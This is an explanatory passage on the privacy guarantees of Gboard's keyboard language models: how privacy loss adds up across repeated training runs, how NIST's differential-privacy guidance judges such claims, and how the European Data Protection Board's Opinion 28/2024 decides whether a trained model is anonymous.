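Each new training run adds to what a patient attacker could learn. By mid-2023, Google had reported four models with formal guarantees for Spanish in Spain, including two versions of the same next-word model. Their rhos were 0.81, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.89. For a phone that contributed as much as the rules allowed to all four, the total is 2.57, or an epsilon of 18 by the simple conversion. The detection rate with 0.1% false alarms could reach 21%, compared with 3.5% for the first model alone.

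Stronger guarantees slow the growth of the combined epsilon as more models are trained, but don't stop it. Ten models with a rho of 0.215 each would have a combined epsilon of about 16.

Google's figures don't include a limit on a user's total privacy loss across models. For many long-term users a finite limit may not exist, because some Gboard models had no differential privacy guarantee until 2025. No guarantee limits what those models could reveal about the people whose text trained them.

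The calculated totals probably overstate the risk to most secrets. Few phones take part as often as the rules allow, and a remark typed in one week can affect only the models trained on that week's text. The totals are more relevant to facts that people type for years, such as an address or the name of a medicine.

### How authorities judge the claims

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished its guidance on claims like these, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidance arranges what a buyer or auditor should check in a pyramid, with the privacy parameters at the top, and lists common hazards. NIST says the lack of standards makes it hard to judge a software seller's promise that, for instance, nobody could ever be identified.

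Two of the hazards apply directly to keyboards. In a presentation on the draft, NIST warned that noise affects small groups more, which fits Google's difficulty in giving small language communities both good suggestions and strong guarantees. NIST also warned that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data from hackers. Users depend on encryption and secure hardware to protect the text that Google's newer system stores.

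According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the vendor Captain Compliance, NIST encourages organizations to publish their parameters and warns that an epsilon above about 10 may not give meaningful protection, especially to people whose data is unusual. By that standard, Gboard's 2023 next-word model for Portugal (13.69), its 2025 model for Spanish in Mexico (11.58) and SwiftKey's target (14) are doubtful. Apple and Meta give too little information for anyone to judge their training on typed text.

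A cutoff of 10 is a useful warning but a crude test. The Portuguese guarantee still limits an attacker with a 0.1% false alarm rate to detecting at most 12% of participants, which is some protection, though much less than the English model gives.

European regulators ask a different question, which is whether the model still contains personal data in the legal sense. If it does, data protection law applies to the model as well as to the text that trained it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

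- The chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The chance that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering every method of identifying people that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. For a model on millions of phones, that should include attacks by people who have copied it. The opinion mentions differential privacy as a technique that can support a claim of anonymity, and regulators can also consider how well the model resists known attacks. But the board set no maximum epsilon, so a company can't establish anonymity by publishing its epsilon alone.

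A guarantee like the English model's, backed by audits of the released model, would be good evidence of anonymity for the people whose typing trained it. It would be weaker evidence for a family that shares a secret, and no evidence for someone whose details came from a public web page. The legal test covers these people too, because their data also went into the model.
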